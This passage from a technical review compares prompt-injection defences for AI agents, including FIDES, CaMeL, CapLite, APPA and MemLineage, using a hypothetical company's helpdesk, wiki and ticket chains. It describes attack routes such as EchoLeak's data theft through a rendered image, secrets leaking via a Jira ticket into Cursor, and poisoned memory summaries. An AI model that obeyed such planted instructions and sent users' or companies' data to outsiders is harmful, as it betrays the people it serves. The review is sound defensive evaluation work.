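They also protect the agent's history. After each step, the software computes a hash, a short fingerprint, from the previous hash, the signature on the tool call and the result. If anyone changes an old result, the hashes after it no longer match. At Tilbrook, the hashes would prove that the wiki returned the "Known faults" page on Monday with the outsider's paragraph in it, but not who wrote that paragraph. The inherited policy would stop the theft only if somebody had already limited where the agent may send customer records.

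Rajagopalan and Rao report that their system detected every attack in six categories, with no false alarms and 1.8% overhead. They don't say how many trials they ran, and they left the full evaluation for a later version. They built the system on a platform made by Rajagopalan's company, MACAW Security. Their proofs about policies are better evidence than the detection rate.

### Labels that persist in an agent's memory

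The Friday job at Tilbrook is harder to handle with signatures. The company's own account saves the summary, so a genuine signature would confirm that the account saved it but wouldn't show where its contents came from.

MemLineage, the system that Ouyang and Hou built, deals with this case in an agent's long-term memory. Each entry has a signature and a list of the earlier entries that were in front of the model when it wrote the new one. Each link in the list has a weight between 0 and 1 that estimates how much the earlier entry influenced the new one. Trust runs from 0 for trusted entries to 3 for text from outside, and a new entry *c* takes the worst value among the parents *p* whose weight *w* exceeds a threshold τ:

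trust(*c*) = max { trust(*p*) : *w*(*p*, *c*) > τ }

When the agent later proposes a sensitive call, code checks the entries used to justify it and blocks the call if any are untrusted. The agent can still use untrusted entries to answer questions.

One test closely resembles Tilbrook's Friday and Monday. In the first session, the agent summarised an outside document into memory. In the second, it recalled only the summary and proposed an email. With signatures alone, the summary counted as trusted and the email went out. MemLineage kept the link to the outside document and blocked the email.

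Most of the results come from a scripted test in which fixed code stands in for the agent, so they show little more than that the mechanism works as designed. Ouyang and Hou also ran the two-session task on live models. GPT-5.3-Codex made the unwanted call in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none with MemLineage, though with so few trials the true rate with MemLineage could still be as high as 16%. In six pairs from AgentDojo's banking suite, one attack succeeded without a defence and none succeeded with MemLineage. The version that replaces an attacker's values with trusted ones completed five of the six tasks, compared with two for the undefended agent, but the researchers took the trusted values from the benchmark's own answers. A company would need a connected system that could verify such values.

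The weights are the weak point, because a threshold that preserves a label through one summary can lose it over a chain of summaries. Suppose the first link has a weight of 0.9 and each later link is 0.7 times the one before, because a summary of a summary resembles the original less and less. The fifth link then has a weight of 0.9 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.22. With a threshold of 0.3, the label is lost there, and MemLineage by default treats an entry with no strong parent as trusted. A threshold of 0.1 would preserve the label.

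The label also disappears if the agent saves an entry without recording what it had read. MemLineage has a strict setting that closes this gap by refusing sensitive calls based on entries with no recorded parent, but it also blocked a legitimate reminder that the user had written directly. Writing an entry takes about 0.2 milliseconds and checking one takes less than 0.1, so speed is not a problem.

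Ouyang and Hou point out that FIDES does not keep its labels when an agent writes a derived entry to memory. NeuroTaint keeps them, but only to investigate a finished run. None of these systems controls a wiki or an issue tracker. If Tilbrook's Friday job used MemLineage, it could trace its summary to outside text but would still have nowhere on the wiki page to record that origin.

### Transfers between agents

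Text can lose the label recording its origin when it passes between agents, as well as between products. Multi-CaMeL handles this by keeping instructions and data in separate channels, and it assumes that the software connecting the agents is sound. *Agentic AI Defense* (Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues, 2026) considers what happens when an attacker controls an intermediate agent, which may then alter the labels it passes on.

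They test the case of an instruction hidden in an image, which becomes readable only when a tool decodes it. Their defence sits in the MCP layer, through which every tool call and every message between agents must pass:

1. When a decoding tool returns text, the layer marks it untrusted and signs the record with a key that no agent has.
2. The agent receives only a reference to the record. Anything a tool later produces from that record is untrusted too.
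3. The layer keeps its own ledger of what has entered each agent's context, and updates it when one agent sends a message to another.
4. Before a critical call, such as sending email, the layer looks up everything the call depends on. It blocks the call if it finds anything untrusted there or in the agent's context.

All 24 test attacks succeeded without a defence, 15 got past each of two text filters, and none got past the signed labels. The labels survived one, three, five and ten transfers between agents, and every attempt to alter or remove them failed.

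Simple taint tracking without signatures also stopped all 24 attacks. The signature mattered only when a label passed through a compromised agent to a checker in another organisation or network that had no access to the ledger. The ledger protects against an agent presenting a genuine "trusted" label that belongs to an unrelated value. Yocam and colleagues switched off each part in turn and found that neither could replace the other. According to their comparison, SafeFlow, another information-flow system for groups of agents, also blocks calls as they happen but does not sign its labels.

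The tests were small and used only one model, with half a billion parameters, although ordinary code makes the decision to block and doesn't depend on the model. Only three legitimate tasks tested how much work the defence obstructs. It blocked one of them, paying an invoice whose number a tool had read from an image, until an authorised step marked that number as trusted.

Two assumptions matter more for Tilbrook. The layer labels data untrusted only if it is the output of a tool on its list of decoders or derives from that output. A tool that reads a wiki page is not a decoder, so the page would count as trusted unless Tilbrook added the tool to the list, which would mean distrusting the whole connector. The guarantee also covers only transfers that the layer handles. Yocam and colleagues exclude cases where an agent rewords an instruction and passes it on by another route, and a connector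 that copies tickets at night also bypasses the layer.

Signatures address tampering, and nobody at Tilbrook tampers with a label. Its products have no place to keep one.

### A test across several products

No published account describes a deployment in which a label recording where text came from stayed correct across several vendors' products. Such a deployment would settle much of this disagreement. Text would enter through one vendor's helpdesk, pass through another's issue tracker and reach a third's wiki, and an agent reading the wiki page days later would still receive the correct label.

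Microsoft's prototypes come closest to preserving labels between systems. GitHub's MCP server attaches labels to its results, and GitHub's Copilot command-line agent carries them from one tool call to the next. Microsoft's Agent Framework can do the same with other servers, including those for Microsoft's mail and Teams tools, through the company's open-source gateway. A label attached in one product can therefore restrict what the agent does in another.

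All of these products belong to Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, and the work is experimental. The command-line agent doesn't yet enforce labels for servers other than GitHub's, or for all of GitHub's tools. *Package ifc*, the documentation for the labels in GitHub's server, says that the server only defines them and a separate service enforces them. The labels follow data through an agent's run. Tilbrook would need a product that stores a label with a message and returns it to a different agent the following week, and Microsoft does not describe one.

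To add another product to the gateway, somebody has to describe the structure of each tool's results, write a function that computes the results' labels, and write or choose a policy for the tool. Tilbrook could do this for its helpdesk, issue tracker and wiki without waiting for the vendors. It would still have to change the connector and the Friday job so that they copied the customer's identity along with the text.

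A useful trial would count how many labels were still correct after each hop and how many internal pages ended up untrusted once the labels were accurate. If outside text has reached nearly every page, accurate labels will restrict the agent almost as much as distrusting the whole wiki. If it has reached only a few pages, such as a list of known faults, the agent could use the rest of the wiki freely.

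## What protection costs in finished work and human attention

Even with perfect labels, an agent that enforces them strictly will refuse some work its user wanted done. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, February 2026) puts the loss at up to 30% of task completion on AgentDojo, citing the original FIDES and CaMeL papers. Its authors support enforcement, and six of the eight had worked on FIDES. The loss can be larger on small models, where CapLite and CaMeL each roughly halved the number of tasks completed.

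### Tokens and dollars

Isolating the planner also uses more tokens, and the amount depends on how often the planner runs. Foerster and colleagues compared adapted versions of CaMeL and FIDES on 17 tasks for an agent that operates a desktop computer from screenshots.

| Set-up | Input tokens | Output tokens | Total compared with no defence | Cost of hosted models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 1.80 million | 13,000 | 1 | None used |
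| CaMeL | 2.95 million | 456,000 | 1.88 times | $5.40 |
| CaMeL with two extra models checking what the agent sees | 10.93 million | 982,000 | 6.57 times | $18.37 |
| FIDES | 51.72 million | 1.87 million | 29.6 times | $76.07 |

CaMeL writes its program once, while FIDES calls the planner again at every step and sends it the full history each time, so its token use grows quickly when a task takes dozens of clicks. Despite using more tokens, FIDES completed fewer tasks on the first attempt. On 60 tasks that the screen-reading model could do without a defence, FIDES completed 33.3% and CaMeL 41.7%. Given five attempts, FIDES completed 66.7% and CaMeL 65.0%.

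The dollar figures leave out the cost of running the model that reads the screen, because it ran on the researchers' own machines. The defended agents also had up to five attempts at each task. If the undefended agent had only one, the multiples are too high. Foerster and colleagues switched off all policies on data, so the figures cover the cost of isolation alone.

Agents that call business tools take far fewer steps and cost much less. Kolluri and colleagues estimated that FIDES with GPT-4o cost 1.5 to 3.3 US cents per AgentDojo task, depending on the suite. Their estimate for a basic agent with the same label checks was 0.4 to 1.1 cents. For a company like Tilbrook, unfinished tasks and staff time would matter more than either amount.

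### The approvals that benchmark scores ignore

Kolluri and colleagues think the 30% figure comes from an unfair comparison. In practice, many ordinary agents ask for permission before they do anything consequential. GitHub Copilot Chat in the Visual Studio Code editor, for instance, runs read-only tools by itself but asks the user before running others. A benchmark grants the undefended agent all these approvals automatically, but counts a task as failed if a policy blocks the defended agent. The usual score therefore compares an agent with unlimited human help to one with none.

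They propose two measures that count the help. Approval load is the total number of human decisions an agent needs on the tasks it completes. The other measure, TCR@*k*, is the task completion rate with at most *k* approvals per task. If there are *n* tasks and the agent needs *v*ᵢ approvals on task *i*, then

approval load = Σ *v*ᵢ, summed over the completed tasks

TCR@*k* = (number of tasks completed with *v*ᵢ ≤ *k*) / *n*

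*v*ᵢ counts every consequential call for an ordinary agent, but only the calls that break a policy for an agent with labels. Setting *k* to zero shows what the agent can do alone, and removing the limit gives the usual benchmark score.

Kolluri and colleagues also built PRUDENTIA, an agent designed to need fewer approvals. It runs on top of FIDES and uses the same enforcement. The table gives its results on AgentDojo's 97 tasks, averaged over five runs.

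| Model | Completed with no approvals: ordinary agent | FIDES | PRUDENTIA | Approval load: ordinary agent | FIDES | PRUDENTIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 50.3% | 42.5% | 59.4 | 7.8 | 23.8 |
| o3-mini | 24.3% | 50.1% | 59.1% | 48.2 | 18.8 | 16.4 |
| o4-mini | 32.8% | 53.2% | 59.4% | 48.6 | 36.8 | 19.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.1% | 57.1% | 72.7% | 52.0 | 41.3 | 7.3 |

By this count, labels let an agent do more work alone. With o3-mini, the ordinary agent completed 62.5% of tasks if somebody approved every request. Without approvals, it completed only 24.3%, while FIDES, which uses labels, completed about twice as many.

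In the paper's headline results, PRUDENTIA completed up to 9 percentage points more tasks without approvals than FIDES (with o3-mini) and had an approval load up to 1.9 times lower (with o4-mini). The gains were larger with GPT-5, at 15.6 points and a load between five and six times lower. With GPT-4o, PRUDENTIA did worse than FIDES on both measures. Planning around labels takes extra reasoning, and GPT-4o is the only one of the four that isn't a reasoning model.

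Approval load excludes unfinished tasks, so it needs to be read alongside the completion rate. FIDES with GPT-4o has a load of only 7.8 partly because it completed 56.3% of tasks even with unlimited approvals. PRUDENTIA also uses more tokens than FIDES and costs 3.9 to 6.3 cents per task with GPT-4o.

The argument works best for a company that would otherwise ask its staff to approve every consequential call. Some products, such as Claude Code, no longer require this, and a company that accepts a classifier's judgement instead would still see the original drop in completed work. Kolluri and colleagues also acknowledge that labels replace approvals only as a defence against attacks. A person may still need to check a payment in case the model has misread the invoice.

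### One endorsement or ten approvals

The planner in FIDES has no information about the policies its calls must pass. PRUDENTIA gives the planner each tool's policy and the current label of the planner's conversation. Before opening a variable that hides untrusted text, the planner is expected to explain why it needs the text and list the calls it plans to make afterwards. It can then choose whether to ask the user to endorse the text.

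Suppose a harmless email contains a to-do list with ten items, and each item needs a call that only trusted data may trigger. If the agent reads the email without the user's endorsement, its conversation becomes untrusted and the user has to approve each of the ten calls. If the user endorses the email first, the text counts as trusted and the agent can complete all ten items after that one decision.

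Sometimes the agent should not ask for any approvals. In one run, the user wanted a summary of the day's appointments and a link from a password-reset email. PRUDENTIA's planner only had to report back to the user, with no consequential calls to follow, so it opened the untrusted text without an endorsement and finished with no approvals.

Endorsing the email saves time but makes a mistake more harmful. If an outsider has hidden an eleventh item in the list, the user's one decision covers that too, whereas separate approvals would have shown the unexpected call. At Tilbrook, an account manager who endorsed the "Known faults" page would also endorse the stranger's paragraph. Kolluri and colleagues deliberately offer no similar one-step release for confidential data, because whether to release it depends on the situation. But their rule allows an outgoing message if either the decision to send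 it is trusted or the recipient is permitted to read the data. Once the manager had endorsed the page, the agent could email customer records to the stranger without asking again.

### How well people judge the requests

PRUDENTIA's tests assume that the person approves every legitimate request and stops every attack. *SPIDES* (2026), which applies information-flow control to browser agents and borrows the TCR@*k* measure, makes the same assumption.

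Real people do much worse. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tested several approval prompt designs, each on 120 unsafe requests and 120 legitimate ones. With a conventional prompt, participants approved 66 of the unsafe requests (55.0%). With a prompt designed around the consequences of the action, they approved 29 (24.2%).

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. A plain chronological log with the same facts led to 39 unsafe approvals, compared with 29 for the consequence-oriented prompt, and that difference could be due to chance. Participants also approved slightly fewer legitimate requests with the consequence-oriented prompt (85.8%) than with the conventional one (91.7%).

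These results weaken the claim that no attack can succeed against PRUDENTIA, since about a quarter of the unsafe requests got through even with the best prompt. They also strengthen the case for labels, which can supply facts for the prompt and reduce how often prompts are needed. Kolluri and colleagues left the design of such prompts to future work.

### What can clear a refused call

AgentDojo may understate how much work strict labels prevent in longer sessions. In most of its tasks, the agent reads something and then acts once, so restrictions on later actions hardly matter. An employee who keeps one conversation open all morning loses much more work if the agent reads an untrusted email early on.

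*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) describes which steps can let a stopped agent continue. Its system, the Agentic Permissions Policy Algebra, keeps one label for the conversation and updates it with the same kind of join that FIDES uses.

A join can't add a permitted reader or raise the trust level, so reading more data can't fix a call that failed because the recipient isn't a permitted reader or the trust level is too low. An agent that responds to a refusal by looking for more evidence, as a person might, can only lose more permissions.

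Something outside the model has to clear a blocked call. An authority can approve the call, or trusted code can produce a cleaner version of the data, for instance by removing personal details. If a rule requires steps in a certain order, such as recording legal clearance before sending contract terms, the agent can satisfy it by completing the missing step. When APPA blocks a call, it shows the agent which of these options the company's policy allows.

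APPA checks each call twice. Before the call runs, it works out what the conversation's label would be afterwards. For example, one test tool reads a confidential legal packet and emails it in a single call. The agent hasn't read anything confidential yet, so checking only the current label would allow the email. APPA includes the packet's label in advance and refuses the call if the recipient isn't allowed to read the packet. After the call, APPA checks the actual result before the model sees it, because a tool can return more sensitive data than its description declares.

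The authority may be a person, a fixed rule or another model, and the company sets limits on what it can approve. Each approval covers one exact call, with the recipient and contents filled in, and expires when that call runs. A person approving the ten-item email this way would have to make ten decisions instead of PRUDENTIA's one endorsement, but a hidden eleventh item would need its own approval.

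### Reading untrusted text in a disposable branch

The agent can also avoid the block by reading the untrusted text in a branch, which APPA lets it create as a copy of the conversation with the same label. Reading the text lowers the branch's label but not the main conversation's. The agent can then discard the branch.

In one test task, the user asks the agent to read a public forum thread about deployment timeouts, post a reply naming the software version where the problem began, and then file an internal ticket requesting a 45-minute timeout. Under ordinary tracking, reading the thread makes the whole conversation untrusted, so the agent can't file the ticket. With APPA, a branch can read the thread and post the reply. The main agent, which hasn't seen the thread, files the ticket using the figure in the user's request.

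If the main agent needs something from the thread, the branch can return it as a restricted answer like those in FIDES. The company has to decide whether to trust that answer, because a malicious thread could still supply the wrong version number. Discarding a branch doesn't undo its actions outside the conversation, so the forum reply stays posted.

### APPA's results and the policies behind them

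Kravchenko and colleagues tested three models in 6,600 episodes, a total that includes the comparison set-ups. They used AgentThreatBench, an existing set of 24 tasks, and Bench-Corp, a set of 20 corporate workflows they wrote. In half the episodes, an extra prompt encouraged the agent to follow instructions it found in data. No attack succeeded in the 1,320 episodes where APPA enforced its policies. Task completion ranged from 64.2% to 91%, depending on the benchmark, model and prompt.

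APPA's policies barely reduced task completion on Bench-Corp but reduced it much more on AgentThreatBench. On Bench-Corp, agents completed 87% to 91% of tasks with the policies on and 88% to 93% with them off. On AgentThreatBench, they completed 64.2% to 76.7% with APPA and 83.3% to 97.5% with no defence. Part of that gap comes from the scoring, which rejected some correct answers because they lacked an exact phrase.

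Kravchenko and colleagues also tested APPA on Bench-Corp with GPT-5.6 Luna, removing its recovery features one at a time. Completion fell from 88.0% to 56.5% without branches, and to 35.0% when the agent could no longer use the suggested remedies. No attack succeeded in either case, which is good evidence that an agent can keep its protection and still recover much of the work that strict labels block.

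The comparison with FIDES is much less informative, because Kravchenko and colleagues wrote the FIDES policies themselves. Those policies had no rules for several things the benchmark tests, including exact recipients and the order of steps. On Bench-Corp, two FIDES set-ups completed 36% to 46% of tasks and let through 26% to 35% of attacks. These results don't necessarily contradict FIDES's guarantee, because FIDES can only enforce the rules in its policies.

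APPA's results depend on accurate tool descriptions and on policies that the team wrote for these tasks, so a company would have to write its own policies before it could expect similar results. The 1,320 episodes repeat only 44 different tasks. Kravchenko lists an Archestra email address, which suggests a commercial interest in the design. The team measured completed tasks and successful attacks but left approval fatigue to future work, so it is still unknown how much human attention APPA requires.

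### CaMeL and a filter on the same 40 attacks

*The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) compared CaMeL with several lighter-weight defences on the same attacks. The researchers classified prompt injections along nine dimensions, such as whether the text is visible to the user and whether the attack waits for a condition. They found that existing benchmarks leave many combinations untested, so they used a model to rewrite 40 cases from AgentDojo's Workspace suite.

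Each new attack took effect only under a stated condition, concerned the same topic as the user's task, and changed the content of an action or answer without adding an action. The third property makes the test hard for CaMeL, whose fixed plan doesn't protect data values.

None of the original 40 attacks worked against GPT-5.6 Luna, even with no defence. The rewritten attacks succeeded in 17.5% of cases. With CaMeL, they succeeded in 2.5% of cases and the agent completed 27.5% of its tasks. With the PromptArmor filter, they succeeded in 7.5% and the agent completed 90%.

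Each rate comes from one run of 40 cases, so the attack rates represent one success against CaMeL and three against PromptArmor. That difference could easily be chance (the 95% confidence intervals are about 0.1% to 13% for CaMeL and 2% to 20% for PromptArmor), so the test doesn't establish which defence was safer. It does show that CaMeL obstructed much more work in this set-up, because the difference in completed tasks, 11 with CaMeL and 36 with PromptArmor, is far too large to be chance.

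Chang and colleagues repeated the test with two other models. With GPT-4o mini, two attacks got past CaMeL and five got past PromptArmor. With Llama 3.3 70B, one got past CaMeL and two got past PromptArmor. CaMeL let through fewer attacks on all three models, which suggests it is the stronger defence, although each test used the same 40 cases. The effect on completed work depended heavily on the model. Llama completed 25% of tasks with CaMeL and 35% with either PromptArmor or no defence.

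The attacks were also written without either defence in mind. In Bhagwatkar and colleagues' test, adaptive attacks got past PromptArmor far more often. They should gain less against CaMeL, which enforces its rules in code, so PromptArmor's 7.5% probably understates its risk by more than CaMeL's 2.5% does.

### Text that a defence silently drops

A defence that doesn't block any calls can still spoil the work. Hermon, Gupta and colleagues point out in *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) that a model can resist an injected instruction by ignoring the text that contains it. This is harmful if the user wanted that text translated or edited. An ordinary attack score can't detect the problem, because the attack fails whether the model ignores the text or handles it correctly.

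Their benchmark has 1,168 examples designed to reveal it. In one type of example, the user asks for a list of the universities in a document, and someone has planted a question in the document that mentions another university. A hijacked model answers the question. A model that treats the question as data adds that university to the list, and a model that suppresses the question leaves the university out.

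None of the 48 combinations of models, settings and defences scored highly on both security and fidelity. Two Llama models with SecAlign, a defence that trains the model to resist injections, were the most secure. They resisted the planted text in 99.3% of cases but dropped it from their work in 26% and 29%. Without a defence, the larger of the two dropped it in 3.5% of cases but followed it in more than half. Letting models reason for longer improved security and left fidelity almost unchanged.

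These tests covered defences built into the model, so they don't show how much text PromptArmor loses. But the problem matters for any helpdesk, where much of the incoming text is requests. A support agent that drops every sentence resembling an instruction might leave out what the customer wants.

Hermon and colleagues conclude that the right balance depends on how much a hijack costs compared with lost text. A similar calculation can be made for CaMeL and PromptArmor. Let *c* be the cost of an unfinished task, *A* the cost of a successful attack and *q* the share of tasks that contain an attack. If we take Chang and colleagues' rates for GPT-5.6 Luna at face value, and assume the same completion rates when no attack is present, CaMeL is the cheaper choice when

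0.725*c* + 0.025*qA* < 0.10*c* + 0.075*qA*, or *A* > 12.5*c*/*q*

If one task in a thousand contains an attack, a successful attack would have to cost more than 12,500 times as much as an unfinished task. At $5 per unfinished task, that is $62,500. A stolen customer database could well cost more than that, but a misleading summary usually wouldn't. If PromptArmor failed in 75.5% of cases, as it did against those adaptive attacks, and CaMeL's rate stayed the same, the threshold would fall to about $4,300.

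## How the designs fare against the documented chains

The attack rates for CaMeL and PromptArmor come from a simulated workplace. In the real products, attacks also leaked data through images in the agent's answer, without the agent calling any tool to send it. A design can provide every guarantee in its paper and still fail to stop an attack that researchers have carried out.

The table applies four kinds of defence to four of the documented cases. The failures in the filters column happened in the real products or in tests on them. Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on the AgentDojo benchmark, and Xu and colleagues tested CaMeL and CapLite on the same benchmark. Neither team tested the designs on the real products, so the last three columns are inferred from the designs' stated guarantees.

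| Case | Filters and address lists | FIDES-style labels | CaMeL-style plan | CapLite's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zendesk to Jira to Cursor | No filter tested; the model's own refusals failed | Stop the web request if the labels are right; stop the comment if its readers are known too | Stops the web request as unplanned; a planned comment depends on the secret's tags | Stops the web request; doesn't check the text of a comment the developer asked for |
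| Atlassian ticket | No filter tested; an address list has nothing to check | Stop the reply if the internal data has a correct reader list | Stops the reply on the same condition | Doesn't stop the reply if the engineer named the ticket |
| SalesBleed | Trusted URLs failed | Keep the lead's text from the planner; don't check the answer by default | Stops unplanned account queries and Slack posts; doesn't check the answer | Stops unplanned Slack posts; doesn't stop the queries or check the answer |
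| EchoLeak | Input classifier, link filter and image policy all failed | Don't check the answer by default | Doesn't check the answer | Doesn't check the answer |

### Data that leaves through a tool

In Zenity Labs' test, the secret could leave Cursor in a web request or a comment on the Jira ticket. Both are tool calls, so code can inspect them.

CapLite's rule covers the web request most directly, because it would refuse an address that the developer never mentioned. Xu and colleagues tested this kind of data leak with injected text that told the agent to fetch an attacker's address. The attack succeeded in 85 of 168 attempts against the undefended agent, 69 against IPIGuard, 21 against Progent, and none against CaMeL or CapLite. IPIGuard probably did poorly because it lets the agent add calls that only read data.

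The comment is harder to stop. If the developer asked for a comment on the ticket, CaMeL would include it in the plan and CapLite would commit to it in advance. CaMeL could still block it because of the tags on the secret, but CapLite doesn't restrict what a comment contains.

With FIDES, the outcome depends on how the company combines the two basic policies. Costa and colleagues let a message through if it passed either one. If the Jira tool wrongly labelled the ticket as trusted because a connector's account had created it, that rule would let the web request go out even if the secret had the right reader list. If the company required the permitted-flow check for every outgoing request, that reader list would stop the theft even with the ticket mislabelled. Requiring the check is safer for Cursor, since a company can usually recognise a credentials file by its location, while the origin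 of a copied ticket may be lost.

The Atlassian case resembles Tilbrook's ticket and billing record. The customer can read the reply but isn't allowed to read the internal data, so either FIDES's permitted-flow check or CaMeL's reader tags would block a reply containing that data.

Data could still leave in this case without violating CapLite's guarantee, because the engineer names the ticket and the rule doesn't constrain the text of the reply.

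### Data that leaves in the answer

In the EchoLeak attack, Copilot could not send email on its own, and the data left through an image in its answer (Reddy and Gujral, 2025, *EchoLeak*). The attack got past the input classifier, the image policy, and a filter that removed outside links from answers. The answer gave the user no sign that an outside email was involved.

FIDES and CaMeL check tool calls, and there was no harmful call to check. Hiding the email from the planner would not have been enough either. The user had asked a question about work, so some model had to read the retrieved material, which included internal data and the outsider's email. A quarantined model that read both could still include the image address in its answer, because writing an answer requires no tools.

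These designs have more chances to stop SalesBleed, because the agent had to query the company's accounts before it could leak them. FIDES would keep the lead's text from the planner, and CaMeL would finish its plan before reading that text, so the lead couldn't prompt an extra query in either design. CapLite deliberately lets the agent choose its lookups as it reads, so the lead could still influence them. None of the three would let the lead add a post to Slack, assuming FIDES hid the lead correctly and treated posting as consequential.

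Costa and colleagues treat answers to the user as harmless by default, but say a policy could check every action the planner proposes, including the final answer. APPA does check answers. Kravchenko and colleagues treat the reply as a sink with its own recipients, and a reply that fails the check can't serve as its own approval.

Checking the recipient would stop EchoLeak only if the check counted the server that receives the image request as a reader, because the user is allowed to read the internal data. APPA can also require a minimum level of trust for anything it shows the user, which would block an answer based on a stranger's email unless trusted code had first reduced it to a restricted form. This requirement would also block many ordinary answers about outside email.

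Kravchenko and colleagues tested FIDES and APPA on 150 AgentThreatBench episodes involving planted text in an agent's memory. Their FIDES set-up without hidden variables didn't check what passed from memory to the user. It completed all 150 tasks under ordinary prompts, but when the prompt encouraged the agent to follow embedded instructions, 103 of 150 attacks succeeded. APPA stopped all of them but completed only 71 of the 150 tasks under ordinary prompts. The exact-phrase scoring accounted for more than half of APPA's uncompleted tasks.

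CapLite has no equivalent check. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, a hotel review contains a sentence that the attacker wants the agent to repeat. The agent repeated it when undefended and when protected by CapLite, Progent or IPIGuard. With CaMeL, the agent did not repeat it, because CaMeL's planner never read the review. Xu and colleagues exclude such attacks from CapLite's guarantee, which covers only actions that change something or contact someone.

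A company using any of these designs would therefore still need ordinary code to control what its software loads when it displays an answer. This matters for products besides Copilot and Agentforce. Zenity mentions a flaw in GitLab's Duo assistant that leaked private information through automatically rendered HTML. The vendors' address lists failed because of bugs, but they were applied at the right point, where data could leave the system.

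Reddy and Gujral also recommend keeping outside email separate from internal documents in the prompt. Tags can mark the boundary, but they only work if the model follows them. A stricter design would prevent any model from receiving an untrusted email together with a confidential file, which FIDES's labels could support. Employees could then no longer ask some useful questions, such as whether the price in a supplier's email matches the contract. Microsoft's fixes reportedly included an option to keep Copilot from using outside messages in certain contexts, which similarly limits what employees can ask.

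### Correct labels and complete policies

In most of these attacks, the product that first received the text had enough information about its origin to label it as untrusted. The Atlassian ticket came through a customer portal, the SalesBleed lead came from a public form, and the EchoLeak email had an outside sender. Only the route into Cursor requires the label to be preserved when text is copied from one company's product to another's.

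Reader lists are less certain even after one hop. Costa and colleagues infer an email's readers from its sender and recipients, but they acknowledge that someone may have shared it more widely. In that case the agent may be too cautious and refuse to show the email to somebody who has already seen it. Omitting the customer on the other end of a synced ticket can instead make the agent too permissive, because an outgoing comment then looks internal.

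APPA handles unlabelled tools sensibly. It marks their results as "unknown" and lets the agent use them until a sensitive call depends on the missing label. Trusted code must then supply the label, or APPA refuses the call. This would let a company connect its systems gradually instead of labelling everything at once. But if a Jira tool wrongly labelled data as trusted based on the connector's account, APPA would accept the label because none would be missing.

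CapLite infers the role of each tool and argument from its description instead of labelling data. Xu and colleagues compared its choices with those of a language model that labelled the same tools independently. The two agreed on all 74 tools but on only 57 of the 79 arguments of tools that write. CapLite was stricter on five of the other 22. It treated the remaining 17, including a permission for sharing a file, as dates, times or fixed options, while the language model labelled them important enough to need authorisation. A company adopting CapLite's rule would need to review such choices for its own tools.

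A policy can also become outdated when a product gains a new ability. In ReLeak, a background process at Microsoft followed a link inside a file that Copilot had saved. A company that treated saving a file as private would have been wrong, even if everything in the file was labeled perfectly. The company can't write a rule for the outside request until someone discovers that the file can cause one.

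### Tasks that come from the outsider

In three of the four cases, an employee asked the agent to handle something an outsider had written. Such a request contains only part of the task. If a Tilbrook engineer asks an agent to resolve a ticket, the agent has to read the ticket to find out what the customer wants, and its job is to follow the ticket.

Integrity labels can't separate a genuine request from a malicious one in the same ticket, because both come from the same person. Under a strict trusted-action policy, FIDES would block any consequential action that the planner chose after reading the ticket. CaMeL's planner could write a branch for each kind of request it expected. CapLite would have to choose its actions before reading the ticket, and its plans have no branches, so a vague instruction to resolve the ticket would give it little basis for choosing them.

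APPA offers a more promising approach. Kravchenko and colleagues describe a support agent that reads an untrusted issue in a disposable branch. The branch returns only a ticket number, a severity level and a component. The last two must come from fixed lists, though the severity level could still be false. The main agent can then do routine work, but it can issue a refund only if a manager approves that exact call.

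This amounts to treating the customer as a user with very few rights. One Bench-Corp task tests the idea by asking the agent to make, in order, the file changes listed in a vendor's request. The company's policy lets the agent make the changes suitable for a vendor but blocks a later one that would affect internal infrastructure.

A helpdesk needs a similar limit on what it sends back. Kravchenko and colleagues ran 30 trials in which the recipient was allowed to receive a customer's information and 30 in which they were not. APPA withheld all 30 forbidden deliveries and completed 24 of the permitted ones. Its six failures came from using the wrong reply tool or paraphrasing a required sentence. Both FIDES set-ups blocked all 60 deliveries because the policies written for them didn't connect each record to the people allowed to receive it.

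Rights tied to a particular customer also require the company to know who the customer is. Costa and colleagues note that mail servers can authenticate senders' addresses. Tilbrook's helpdesk drops the result of that check when it creates the ticket, so its agent couldn't safely give a sender extra rights based on who they appeared to be.

### Benchmarks that resemble a company

AgentDojo has email and documents but no ticketing system, and its standard attacks are a weak test of new models. According to Kravchenko and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna followed none of them in 160 Workspace episodes with no defence, while GPT-4o followed 31%.

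Bench-Corp is closer to Tilbrook's situation. Its 20 tasks use simulated systems for personnel, finance, task tracking, a public forum, vendor records and email. One task combines tickets, documents and email by having the agent read a support case, email the customer, inspect financial records and file an internal report without revealing the investigation. Another includes a planted vendor post designed to leak a confidential record through either email or the final answer, so Bench-Corp covers an exit that CapLite's guarantee excludes.

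None of the 20 task descriptions includes text that is copied automatically between systems before the agent reads it. The agent may read a forum post and then write a ticket, but no second agent opens that ticket later. MemLineage's two-session test comes closer to a chain of hops, although the text stays in one agent's memory. A benchmark for Tilbrook would need to start with the outsider's email, then run the connector and the Friday summary before giving the agent its task.

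*FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, turns attack chains from real products into synthetic tests of long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. The company, which shares its name with the filter in the earlier comparisons, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon. Zero successes on AgentDojo therefore don't show that new models are immune. The benchmark measures how susceptible models are to attack, not how well FIDES or CaMeL would contain a model that has been fooled.

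*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) introduces a label-based check called FlowSeal and tests it on an agent connected to real Gmail and Notion accounts through MCP. The test covers a different kind of attack, in which outsiders try to obtain private information through ordinary requests, without prompt injection. In the live test, the agent leaked 34.7% of the protected items when a language model judged each disclosure, and none with FlowSeal. Across all the tests, FlowSeal kept leaks to between 0% and 3.3% and completed 72.4% of legitimate tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best alternative.

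FlowSeal shows that a check outside the agent's conversation can work with real business software. But Shim and colleagues explicitly leave prompt injection out of scope, so the result doesn't show that FlowSeal would have stopped any of the four attacks in the table.

### Zero successes in 1,320 trials

APPA's record of no successful attacks in 1,320 episodes is among the strongest results for any of these designs. If the episodes were independent and each attack had the same probability *p* of succeeding, the chance of seeing no successes would be (1 − *p*)¹³²⁰. The upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

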